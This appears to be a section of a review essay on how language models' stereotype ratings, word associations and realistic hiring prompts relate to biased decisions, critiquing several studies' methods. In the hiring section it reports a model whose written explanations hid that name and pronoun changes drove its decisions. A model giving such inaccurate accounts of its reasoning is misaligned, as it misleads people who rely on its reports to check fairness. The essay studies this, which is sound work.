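Claude-Sonnet-5's competence ratings predicted its choices about education well, but its trustworthiness ratings were a poor predictor of its choices about whom to trust. The correlation for trust was 0.28, which could be due to chance with only 34 regions. The model rated both Shaanxi and Qinghai 3.8 for trustworthiness, but chose the person from Shaanxi in 82% of trust comparisons and the person from Qinghai in 21%.

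The wording of the trust task may explain part of this, because the model had to pick someone to "take responsibility for an important matter", which calls for ability as well as honesty. This would fit the somewhat higher correlation with competence. Across the 31 mainland regions, average income also had a rank correlation of 0.69 with Claude-Sonnet-5's trust choices but only 0.03 with its trustworthiness ratings, so a model's trust choices can depend on different things from its ratings.

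GLM-5.2's choices matched its ratings in one task but went against them in another. It rated Beijing 5.00 for intelligence and Qinghai 2.70. It picked the student from Beijing as likely to do better at university in 76% of comparisons, and the student from Qinghai in 30%. For research potential, it picked the applicant from Beijing in only 24% of comparisons and the one from Qinghai in 91%. It may have treated equally good grades from a poorer region as a sign that the applicant had overcome more. That wouldn't explain why it favoured Beijing in the university task, where the students' records were also equal.

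These correlations support a narrower claim than the contrast between the spreads does. A model's general ratings of groups contain information about its choices between people, but a small change in the question can remove the connection, even within one model and one field.

### One candidate or two

The second direct comparison uses word associations instead of ratings. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They first noted that GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on older tests. It correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of ambiguous BBQ questions. In a set of hypothetical decisions, it answered yes in 90.3% of cases about women and 89.5% of cases about men (reported in the paper's supplement).

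Their word-association test adapts a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words with groups. The researchers give the model a shuffled list of words and two group labels, and the model writes one label after each word. In one run, GPT-4 had to assign "girl" or "boy" to 14 school subjects, half of them sciences and half humanities. It gave "girl" to five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" to five sciences and two humanities. The score adds the share of "girl" words that are humanities to the share of "boy" words that are sciences, and subtracts 1:

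5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

A score of 0 means no association, 1 means a complete match with the stereotype and −1 means a complete reversal.

The relative-decision test puts the same groups and words into a short story. In one version, the model first writes short profiles of Ben and Julia, a married couple. It then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Each person leads a workshop, so neither answer is obviously objectionable. An answer scores 1 if it disadvantages the marginalised group and 0 if it does the opposite, so an average of 0.5 is neutral.

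Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each test. To see whether associations predicted decisions, they gave GPT-4 both tests in the same prompt. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68. If the chance is 50% when there is no association, it rises to about 60% at a score of 0.43 and 73% at a score of 1. In a smaller trial with Llama 3 8B, the increase was similar, but the estimate was much less certain.

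The relationship is clear, but the design made a clear relationship likely. GPT-4 made the decision just after writing its word list, and may simply have stayed consistent with that list. The two tests also used the same groups and words. Bai and colleagues write that the correlation "serves primarily as a sanity check", and they leave open whether associations predict other kinds of decisions.

Their results for race give some reason for doubt. In the large-scale run, GPT-4's score for associating race with good and bad words was 0.998 when the test used the labels "black" and "white", but −0.003 when it used surnames typical of Black and white Americans. Yet GPT-4 tended to recommend applicants with typically Black names for lower-status jobs. Someone who looked only at the surname score would have expected no bias in hiring. The two tests again measured different things, since the association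 test was about how pleasant the words were and the hiring decision was about job status.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the comparison between two people mattered. They had GPT-4 write only one profile and say yes or no to a single assignment. It agreed with 91% of the suggestions that a female student should study science and all of those that she should study humanities. A model can say yes to nearly everyone when places are unlimited, but it has to rank two people when it must divide two roles between them. A small preference can then decide every case, as it can with the Chinese regions.

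The single-candidate answers also showed bias. GPT-4 agreed to 85% of unfavourable assignments for people from marginalised groups and 59% of those for other people, a gap of 26 points. For favourable assignments, the figures were 97% and 93%, a small gap in favour of marginalised groups. Comparing two people is thus the more sensitive test for a preference, and it resembles a company choosing one applicant to hire. Separate yes-or-no answers give a better idea of how often the preference would matter if everyone could be accepted, which is closer to a bank that can approve any number of loans.

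### Do direct questions make models look less biased?

Kumar and colleagues at the company Enkrypt AI conclude more broadly that models avoid stereotypes when a question is openly about bias and reproduce them when it isn't. They used seven tasks to test seven models for nine types of bias, including caste, religion and accent. In one decision prompt, two people arrive at a village feast and the model must say in one word who should eat with the elders. The two might be a Brahmin, from the caste traditionally ranked highest, and a Chamar, from a caste that others long shunned as untouchable.

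Their figures don't support the claim as stated. Four of the seven models averaged higher stereotype scores on the direct tasks than on the indirect ones, and the average over all seven was 0.76 for direct tasks and 0.69 for indirect. Scores also differed greatly between tasks of the same type, as the table shows for two of the models.

| Task | Type | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
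| Choose between two people | Direct | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Say which of two sentences is more plausible | Direct | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Write a short comparison | Partly direct | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Complete a sentence | Indirect | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Fill in a blank | Indirect | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Choose how a text continues | Indirect | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Assign two people to two roles | Indirect | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Averaging these scores is questionable, because 0.5 isn't the neutral point in every task. The text-continuation task offers a stereotyped, a neutral and an irrelevant option, so random answers would score about 0.33 and a model that always chose the neutral option would score 0. The tasks also differ in what the model has to do. The role-assignment prompt includes an instruction to go by "common societal perceptions", which is close to asking for the stereotype. In the sentence-completion task, Kumar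 and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to judge the answers, including its own, and it got the lowest score of the seven models.

Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 0.16 on plausibility could reflect either a strong lean against stereotypes or a general tendency to pick the second sentence. In that task, the two sentences describe the same event, such as someone being told to sit on the floor, but name different groups. The sentence about the marginalised group always comes first, so either explanation would produce a low score, and only a version with the order reversed could separate them. Order alone can't explain every model's score, since GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70 with the same layout.

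Refusals complicate the comparison further. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the decision prompts, and all of its scored answers were stereotypical. In sentence completion, it refused only 1.6%, and 57.4% of its answers were stereotypical. Kumar and colleagues treat this difference as their clearest example of task-dependent bias. But here the decision task, which is the direct one, led to more stereotyped answers.

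To account for refusals, as with the BBQ questions about age, we multiply each score by the share of prompts that the model didn't refuse. This gives 0.771 × 1.00 = 0.771 for decisions and 0.984 × 0.574 ≈ 0.565 for sentence completion. Decisions still look worse, but the gap shrinks from 0.43 to 0.21.

There is a further problem with the decision task. Kumar and colleagues list only 1,227 scored answers out of 2,478 prompts, although a refusal rate of 22.9% would leave about 1,910. They also exclude irrelevant replies and replies that merely repeat the prompt, which may account for the rest. If all the missing answers count as not stereotypical, the order of the two tasks is reversed:

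| GPT-5.4-mini | Scored answers only | Including refusals | Including all unscored prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1.000 | 0.771 | 0.495 |
| Sentence completion | 0.574 | 0.565 | 0.563 |

Which of the three columns to use depends on the question. The first shows what the model does when it gives a usable answer, and the last shows how often someone who sends such a prompt gets a stereotype back. Anyone claiming that one task reveals more bias than another has to specify which of these they mean.

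Kumar and colleagues have better evidence for a difference between insults and compliments. In the fill-in-the-blank task, the models refused 8.7% of caste prompts with a negative description, such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with a positive one, such as "pure". For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. When the models did answer, they nearly always chose the stereotype in both cases. Safety training may be one reason for the difference. A model that declines to insult one group may still praise another, and when candidates compete for a single place, praising one can harm the other as much as an insult would.

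### From knowledge to salaries

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) compared three tasks, each closer than the last to a decision with consequences. The study used four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini, and described people by sex, ethnicity or type of migrant.

In the first task, they told the model that it was, for example, a woman or a Hispanic person, and compared its accuracy between identities on multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects. Only five of 720 comparisons were significantly different, and two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the second task, the user claimed to be male or female and asked whether an answer was correct. Where the difference was significant, the model more often accepted answers from users who claimed to be female, even when the answers were wrong.

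The third task asked what salary the user should request for a job in Denver. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 showed a significant difference, whereas chance would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. The models often suggested substantially lower salaries for women than for men, and mostly lower ones for refugees. Sorokovikova and colleagues then combined the identities with the highest average suggestions into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher suggestions than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. Because they chose this pair based on the earlier results, it illustrates an extreme difference rather than a typical one.

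These results fit the idea that bias appears when a task has practical consequences, but other differences between the tasks could also explain them. The first task assigned an identity to the model, while the other two assigned one to the user. The researchers ran the first two tasks once but asked each salary question 30 times, and repetition makes small differences easier to detect. A salary can also shift by a few thousand dollars, whereas a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. A single bias that grew stronger from task to task can't explain the results, because the models favoured women in grading but men in salary advice.

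None of the three tasks asked for group ratings, so they can't show whether such ratings predict salary advice. They do show that equal treatment in one task is weak evidence of equal treatment in another. Sorokovikova and colleagues would have found almost no unequal treatment if they had run only the knowledge test.

The Chinese data are the best available evidence of how well ratings predict choices. Claude-Sonnet-5's competence ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how it ranked regions when choosing between students, so they account for about half of the variation in that ranking. Its trustworthiness ratings had a correlation of only 0.28 with whom it trusted, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. The ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to which students the model would favour, but a poor guide to whom it would trust with an important matter.

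## Does a more realistic situation change the result?

Making the situation more realistic often changes the measured bias. In hiring tests, adding details about the employer has produced gaps between groups where a bare prompt showed almost none, while adding other details has narrowed or reversed a gap. Hiring provides the clearest evidence because researchers can keep the résumé and the question the same and change only the information about the job.

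### Adding an employer to a hiring prompt

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) built on two earlier tests in which a simple instruction not to discriminate had removed most of the bias. One used short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. The other used real résumés, and Karvonen and Marks took 111 of these, all from information technology. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, such as Tamika Williams (she/her) or Todd Baker (he/him). They then asked the model whether the candidate should get an interview, yes or no.

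Every prompt, simple or realistic, included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another prohibited both favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups. The realistic prompts added that the job was a mid-level IT role at Meta in San Francisco, Palo Alto or Seattle, then included a long passage from Meta's careers page about the company's culture.

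The table averages the published results over the four instructions. A positive gap means that the model interviewed more Black candidates than white ones.

| Model | Racial gap, simple (points) | Racial gap, Meta (points) | Interviewed, simple | Interviewed, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
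| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

With the Meta text, all seven models favoured Black candidates. They also favoured women, by up to 6.8 points, although GPT-4o had already favoured women by 3.8 points in the simple test. The added detail therefore produced unequal treatment opposite to the familiar stereotypes. A score that counts only stereotypical answers would have fallen as these gaps grew, which a reader could have mistaken for an improvement.

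### Which detail made the difference?

The Meta text also made every model more selective, which can widen a gap by itself, because a model that interviews nearly everyone has few borderline cases for a small preference to decide. Suppose a model's résumé scores follow a bell curve, it gives Black candidates a fixed bonus, and it interviews everyone above a cut-off. With the Meta text, Mistral interviewed 40% of candidates and had a gap of 11.6 points. The same bonus would produce a gap of about 6 points at the simple test's interview rate of 87%. Mistral's actual gap in the simple test was 1.9 points, so selectivity probably explains some of the increase but not all of it. For Gemma-2 27B, the same calculation predicts a gap of 0.8 points in the simple test, close to the actual 0.5, so selectivity could explain nearly all of that model's increase.

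Karvonen and Marks also tested selectivity more directly. They kept the Meta text and asked three models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. In some runs, they also told the model that more than 200 people had applied, that only ten could have interviews, and that it should accept roughly the top 10%.

| Model (Meta text, with reasoning) | Racial gap without the rule | Racial gap with the rule | Interviewed without the rule | Interviewed with the rule |
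|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 | 7.7 | 84% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2 | 7.2 | 87% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 4.6 | 80% | 20% |

Karvonen and Marks describe these changes as unpredictable, because reasoning seemed to remove the bias and the rule brought it back. The changes look less erratic when the interview rates are taken into account. For GPT-4o, a single fixed bonus fits all three Meta conditions fairly well. The bonus that gives its 6.6-point gap without reasoning predicts a gap of nearly 5 points at interview rates of both 80% and 20%, because few cases are borderline at either rate. Gemini's bonus, however, predicts a gap of about 4 points with reasoning and no rule, but the actual gap was 0.2, so writing out reasons seems to have reduced Gemini's preference as well as making it more lenient.

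The written explanations did not reveal the remaining bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the name and pronouns changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. For example, it accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams despite "some format issues" but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly for its outdated format.

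The gaps in the three commercial models were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's diversity statements, which were a plausible cause. These models also favoured Black and female candidates when given a description of a Palantir job in Texas. But the text about Palantir welcomed a "wide range of backgrounds", so they didn't test a second company without such language.

For the four open models, the revised prompt named General Motors instead of Meta and added the top-10% rule. Mistral's gap fell from 11.6 to 5.7 points, while Gemma-2's rose from 2.1 to 5.3. Mistral also selected 66% of candidates for interviews, up from 40%, even though the revised prompt included an instruction to be strict. Because the company and the rule changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

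Several other explanations are possible because Karvonen and Marks didn't test the company's name, location and culture text separately, or add an irrelevant passage of the same length. They also didn't run the realistic prompts without anti-bias instructions, so the instructions may have failed to prevent the gaps or may have helped to cause them. The effect of changing the instruction differed between models. Mistral's gap was 4 points under the instruction that ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups and 13 to 15 points under the others. Gemini's gap was 11 points under that instruction and 5 to 11 points under the others.

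### Colleges instead of names

Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymised résumés that indicated race only through membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, indicated Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory indicated white ones. With the Meta text in place, all four open models still favoured candidates from the Black colleges, by 2.3 to 7.6 points, even though the résumés had no names.

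Colleges also differ in prestige and specialisms, so the models may have responded to something other than race. To check this, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They treated the difference between the average activations for Black and white people in the invented scenarios as a direction that represents race. During the hiring test, they moved the activations to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender.

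With names, the edit reduced the average racial gaps to 1 point or less. With colleges, Gemma-3 12B went from favouring the Black colleges by 7.6 points to favouring the other colleges by 2.1 points. Because the direction came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, this is good evidence that the college effect depended partly on race. However, the edit also affected the overall interview rate. With the Meta text and names, it raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B interviewed from 53% to 67%.

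### Changing the place, date and audience

*Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) kept StereoSet's answer options but changed the situation around them. Each prompt placed the model in a country and a year, as a person similar to or unlike the group being described, and presented the remark as a direct statement, ordinary conversation or gossip. The model then had to choose the option that most people would consider typical. The score was the share of stereotypical choices among all valid answers, including unrelated ones, so random answers would score 33%, not 50%.

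They used two protocols. The detailed one put each of 50 single-sentence items into 360 situations, which combined 12 countries, five years, three styles and two observers. The broad one covered 4,229 items in both StereoSet formats, with 72 situations and two baseline versions for each. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the score in the detailed protocol. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

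| Model | 1990 instead of 2030 | Gossip instead of a direct statement | Observer unlike the group instead of similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 9.1* | 7.0* | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 6.4* | 3.1* | 13.3* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.1* | 4.1* | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.9* | 4.8* | 3.2* |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.0* | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 11.7* |

The date has the most reliable effect. In the broad protocol, all eight models chose more stereotypes for 1990 than for 2030, by 1.5 to 8.0 points depending on the model and format. These included Grok, so its unclear result in the detailed protocol is probably due to the small number of items.

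Gossip had less consistent effects. In the broad protocol, it raised the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 and MiMo V2 Flash. It lowered the single-sentence scores of Mistral 7B, Nemotron Ultra and two Llama models by 0.6 to 2.6 points.

The observer effect needs the most caution. Grok showed an increase of 11.7 points on 50 single-sentence items. On the 1,847 single-sentence items in the broad protocol, it showed a decrease of 0.7 points, which could be due to chance, although it still showed an increase of 6.5 points on the two-sentence items. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no clear effect in either protocol. DeepSeek showed the largest effect, but Basu and Chakraborty didn't run it in the broad protocol.

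These comparisons replace one detail with another. For three models, Basu and Chakraborty also report the effect of adding a place and date to a premise that had neither. The average score fell in all three, by 2.8 to 6.1 points in Llama 3.3 70B and by 10.9 to 16.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. The larger drop may partly reflect confusion, because with the added details Llama 3.1 8B chose the stereotype about 36% of the time, close to the rate expected from random choice.

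A higher score for 1990 doesn't necessarily mean that a model became more prejudiced, because the question was what most people would consider typical, and people in 1990 may well have accepted more stereotypes. The date also specifies whose beliefs the question is about, which Davani and colleagues treat as part of the stereotype. Basu and Chakraborty accept that their test may measure knowledge of stereotypes, but argue that changes in this knowledge could still affect the applications that use it.

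Their small hiring test has the same ambiguity. They asked which of three candidates most hiring managers would prefer in a given place and year. One candidate was a Howard graduate who had led diversity initiatives, and GPT-3.5 picked this candidate 20% of the time for 2024 and 2% of the time for 1985. Claude and Gemini models always picked a Harvard graduate who had worked at McKinsey. The candidates also differed in experience, so this test can't isolate the effect of race.

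### The wording of a job advertisement

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the wording of the job advertisement instead of the employer. They asked six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Twenty invented advertisements used "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and another twenty used "communal" words such as "collaborative" and "supportive".

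Women averaged 6.72 for the agentic advertisements and 7.53 for the communal ones, while men averaged 6.85 and 7.11. Women therefore scored 0.13 points below men for the agentic jobs and 0.42 points above them for the communal ones. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for women in agentic advertisements, although the larger gap favoured women. The agentic advertisements also had different job titles, such as Regional Director instead of Patient Care Coordinator. When the researchers hid the titles, communal wording still raised women's scores by 0.69 points and men's by 0.28, so the descriptions accounted for most of the effect.

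For race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 20 pairs of advertisements with the same title. The inclusive version welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds. The exclusionary version asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit", which can be code for hiring people of the same race and class.

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | Exclusionary wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
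| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |

Exclusionary wording lowered Black candidates' scores the most, but white candidates still had the lowest average. It cut Black candidates' lead over white candidates from 1.29 points to 0.09. The change in scores suggests a penalty for Black candidates, but comparing the two groups under the exclusionary wording shows nearly equal scores.

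The averages also hide a reversal in Mistral, which rated the other groups 1.27 points below white candidates when the wording was exclusionary. The experiment had no neutral advertisement, so it can't show whether the inclusive wording widened the gap or the exclusionary wording narrowed it.

This strong response to inclusive language contrasts with the Meta test, in which removing diversity statements made little difference. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested smaller models, and each candidate profile contained only a race or gender label, a statement that the candidate was looking for a job, and a note that no other background was available. They acknowledge that such sparse profiles probably exaggerate the label's effect.

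In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 real job advertisements from India and found more familiar stereotypes. They asked models to choose between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". Llama 3.1 8B was more likely to pick the woman when an advertisement mentioned empathy or writing, and the man when it mentioned aggression, supervision or coding. The words in the advertisements explained nearly half of the variation in the model's probability of picking the woman.

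However, real advertisements for different occupations use different words, so the model may have responded to the occupation rather than the style. Ministral also chose the woman for only 1.4% of the jobs and Gemma-2 for 87.3%, and wording can change only a few decisions when a model favors one gender so strongly.

### Other realistic hiring tests

Tests with realistic job details sometimes find smaller gaps than those in the Meta test. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of matching candidates for 6,007 real American jobs, giving each job's title, employer and location. Nine of the 13 models released since 2024 favoured applicants with typically Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear racial gap. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured typically white names by 2.1 points, slightly more than real employers did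 in an earlier field experiment.

Gao and colleagues found that a model can favour Black applicants without anti-bias instructions. Their prompts also contained no culture text or top-10% rule, which may be why the gaps were smaller. They didn't test a version without the job details, so their results can't show whether those details widened or narrowed the gaps.

Two other studies found little or no effect. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) independently varied many features of detailed profiles and found that the model gave minimal weight to gender and ethnicity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a test in which Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the name on applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction.

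Moving the test to another country gave mixed results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used Japanese résumés and companies and found that five models favoured women, as other models had in Western tests. The preference was slightly stronger in finance than in healthcare. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models in a Singapore setting, using anonymous résumés that indicated ethnicity and gender through details such as languages and hobbies. Résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those that suggested Malay or Indian women. This bias ran in the opposite direction to that in the American college test, although the country, the groups and the cues all differed.

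The type of decision can also change the result. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, found that most models selected women slightly more often than men for benefits such as promotions and loans, but generally selected both at similar rates for layoffs or evictions. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested both hiring and pay decisions using the same résumés. Across seven older models, women were about 14% more likely than men to be hired, but most of the models offered them less pay.

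The role a prompt assigns to the model can also matter. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In both roles, all five models gave average estimates that were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions of the résumés than for the female versions. The male versions also contained more masculine descriptions, such as "technical lead" where the female version had "people manager". The researchers therefore repeated the test with four models on 300 résumés whose male and female versions had identical descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates of three models in the recruiter role, but of only one in the HR expert role.

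## Does knowing more about a person reduce stereotyping?

Knowing more about a person reduces stereotyping when the added facts are clear and directly relevant to the judgment. Experiments on people support this fairly well. The evidence on language models is weaker, partly because the most detailed studies gave models facts that were only loosely related to the question, or that another model had invented.

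### What experiments on people found

In 1980, Locksley and colleagues reported that a little information about a person could completely displace a stereotype. *Stereotypes and Tacit Inference* (Dunning and Sherman, 1997) reports that gender stereotypes no longer affected how aggressive participants judged someone to be once they had concrete information about that person. Other researchers found that the stereotype survived. Their participants judged the same act to be more aggressive when a man did it than when a woman did, as if they had started from a different assumption about each sex and then added the facts.

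Kunda and Sherman-Williams (1993), in *Stereotypes and the construal of individuating information*, found that stereotypes affected judgment when people used them to fill in a missing detail, which helps to reconcile these results. Participants read that either a construction worker or a housewife had hit someone annoying. They imagined the construction worker punching a coworker and the housewife spanking a naughty child, and they judged the construction worker to be more aggressive. This difference disappeared when the description specified what the person had done.

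Kunda and Sherman-Williams had asked participants to describe what they imagined, which may have encouraged them to fill in details. Dunning and Sherman therefore tested people's memory instead. In one example, participants read that a nun, or a rock musician, was unhappy about the amount of liquor at a party. The test was whether participants would falsely remember reading that the nun objected to the large amount or the musician to the small amount. Across five experiments, participants tended to misremember in the direction of the stereotype. People who scored low on a sexism questionnaire made gender-based inferences just as often as people who scored high.

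Stereotypes have much less influence when the behaviour is clear. Mangels and Degner (2023), in *When the punk wishes you a great day, he still appears friendly*, showed participants sentences in which, for example, a bodybuilder, an old man or someone called Leslie easily picked up a stack of boxes. Participants then said whether the word "strong" had appeared in the sentence. People who have inferred that the person is strong tend to be slower to say no. Earlier studies had found weaker inferences when the behaviour contradicted the stereotype. In four new experiments with 1,004 participants, people readily inferred traits from behaviour, but stereotypes had the expected effect in only one experiment, and that effect was small.

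A review by Rubinstein and Jussim (2025), *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments*, cites a large meta-analysis with a similar result. Highly relevant facts about a person had an average correlation of 0.71 with people's judgments (about 50% of the variation), compared with 0.25 (about 6%) for group membership, even when participants knew nothing else. The comparison somewhat favours facts, because experimenters can make a fact as decisive as they like. A vague reference letter would have less effect.

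Rubinstein and Jussim also reviewed indirect tests, most of which measure how quickly people pair individuals with words. Relevant facts usually weakened stereotypes about traits such as intelligence, and sometimes reversed them, but had little or no effect on how positively people felt about members of different groups. If models behave similarly, adding grades to a probe might reduce bias when they choose a student but not when they choose a friend.

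### How far should a fact move a judgment?

Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015) note in *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals* that there is dispute over whether people can use group information rationally when they judge individuals. People's judgments can be compared with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change an earlier estimate.

Suppose that an employer wants to estimate two candidates' skill at a job on a scale from 0 to 100. She believes that the average is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. One candidate comes from each group, and both score 70 on the same assessment. If skills and measurement errors follow bell curves, her best estimate for each candidate is

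estimate = *w* × score + (1 − *w*) × group average

The weight *w* is the variance within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the assessment's errors. If the variance within the group is 100, a test with a typical error of 5 points gets a weight of 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.8, while an interview with a typical error of 20 points gets 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2.

| What the employer knows | Weight | Estimate, group A | Estimate, group B | Gap |
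|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group, or the group and an irrelevant fact | 0 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| One rough interview | 0.20 | 62 | 54 | 8 |
| Five independent rough interviews, averaging 70 | 0.56 | 65.6 | 61.1 | 4.4 |
| One precise test | 0.80 | 68 | 66 | 2 |

The more reliable the evidence, the less the group matters, and several weak pieces of evidence together can have much of the effect of one strong piece. A remaining gap doesn't prove that the employer ignored the evidence or that she is right. If the two groups have the same average, the entire gap is an error, and the law or basic fairness may forbid her to use even an accurate average.

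The example also shows why vague information is risky. Suppose the employer grades the precise test herself and, because of the stereotype, marks an ambiguous answer from the group B candidate 5 points lower. Her estimate for that candidate falls from 66 to 62, and the gap grows from 2 points to 6. She has now counted the group twice, in her starting point and in her reading of the evidence.

### What BBQ's two versions test

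BBQ allows a similar comparison in models. In the scene after the mathematics class, the right answer to the ambiguous version is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds facts about the two children that make "the boy" the right answer. If the children's roles are swapped, the right answer is "the girl".

A model can get the disambiguated version wrong because it misread the passage or because it followed the stereotype. To separate these causes, researchers need to compare items whose right answer fits the stereotype with items whose right answer contradicts it. If a model gets 90% of both kinds right, its errors look like reading mistakes. If it gets 96% of the first kind and 84% of the second, the 12-point difference suggests bias, even though its overall accuracy is still 90% on a test with equal numbers of each.

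Results from the ambiguous version alone can be misleading, because a model that always answered "unknown" would get every ambiguous item right and every disambiguated item wrong. GPT-4's 98% in the study by Bai and colleagues came from ambiguous questions, as did the more recent result that Jev named a person only 2% of the time. Those scores show that the models rarely guessed when the facts were missing, but not whether they used the facts when they had them.

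The disambiguated version is also an easy test for a capable model, because the added sentences almost state the answer. In the employer example, such evidence would have a weight close to 1. A model could have strong stereotypes and still score nearly 100%, just as Kunda and Sherman-Williams's participants judged specific acts without relying on stereotypes about housewives. Most résumés and references are more informative than BBQ's ambiguous version but less conclusive than its disambiguated one, so BBQ scores are weak evidence of how a model would judge them.

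### A profile or a conversation

A chatbot may learn about a user from a stored profile or from what the user writes. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, compared the two using 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's questions with no information about the respondent, with a profile, or after a conversation. The profile listed age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the conversation, a simulated user mentioned the same kinds of facts while asking for career or investment advice.

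The main measure, the homogenisation rate, is the share of respondents for whom the model's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the respondent's own answers were. Another real member of the group would be closer about half the time, so the human baseline is 50%. Zhong and colleagues also compared the model with real people on how much the groups differed from each other and how much answers varied within each group. Each table cell gives the profile figure first, then the conversation figure.

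| Model | Homogenisation rate | Differences between groups (people = 1) | Variation within groups (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% → 20% | 0.52 → 0.48 | 0.58 → 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% → 44% | 1.03 → 0.60 | 0.75 → 0.52 |
| QwQ-32B | 67% → 52% | 1.77 → 1.25 | 1.04 → 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% → 47% | 1.40 → 0.47 | 0.49 → 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% → 40% | 1.40 → 0.94 | 0.57 → 0.47 |
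| GPT-5.1 | 81% → 32% | 0.95 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83% → 72% | 1.46 → 1.10 | 0.57 → 0.38 |

The homogenisation rate was lower with the conversation in all seven models. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a compact profile prompts a model to retrieve a group stereotype, and that spreading the same signals over a conversation partly prevents this. The differences between groups also shrank in every model, which supports their conclusion. However, in every model except GPT-5.1, the variation within groups shrank too. The conversation made everyone more alike in those six models, which reduces the contrast between groups without capturing what is distinctive about each person.

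The accuracy figures raise the same doubt. Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between a model's answers and the respondent's. GPT-5.1 scored 0.58 with no information, 0.61 with the profile, 0.54 after the career conversation and 0.57 after the investment conversation. Four of the seven models were less accurate after either kind of conversation than with no information about the respondent.

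This is less surprising given that GPT-5 played the user in these conversations, working from the demographic profile. It invented any further details to fit that profile, so they could make a simulated user seem more individual but contained no new evidence about the real respondent's values.

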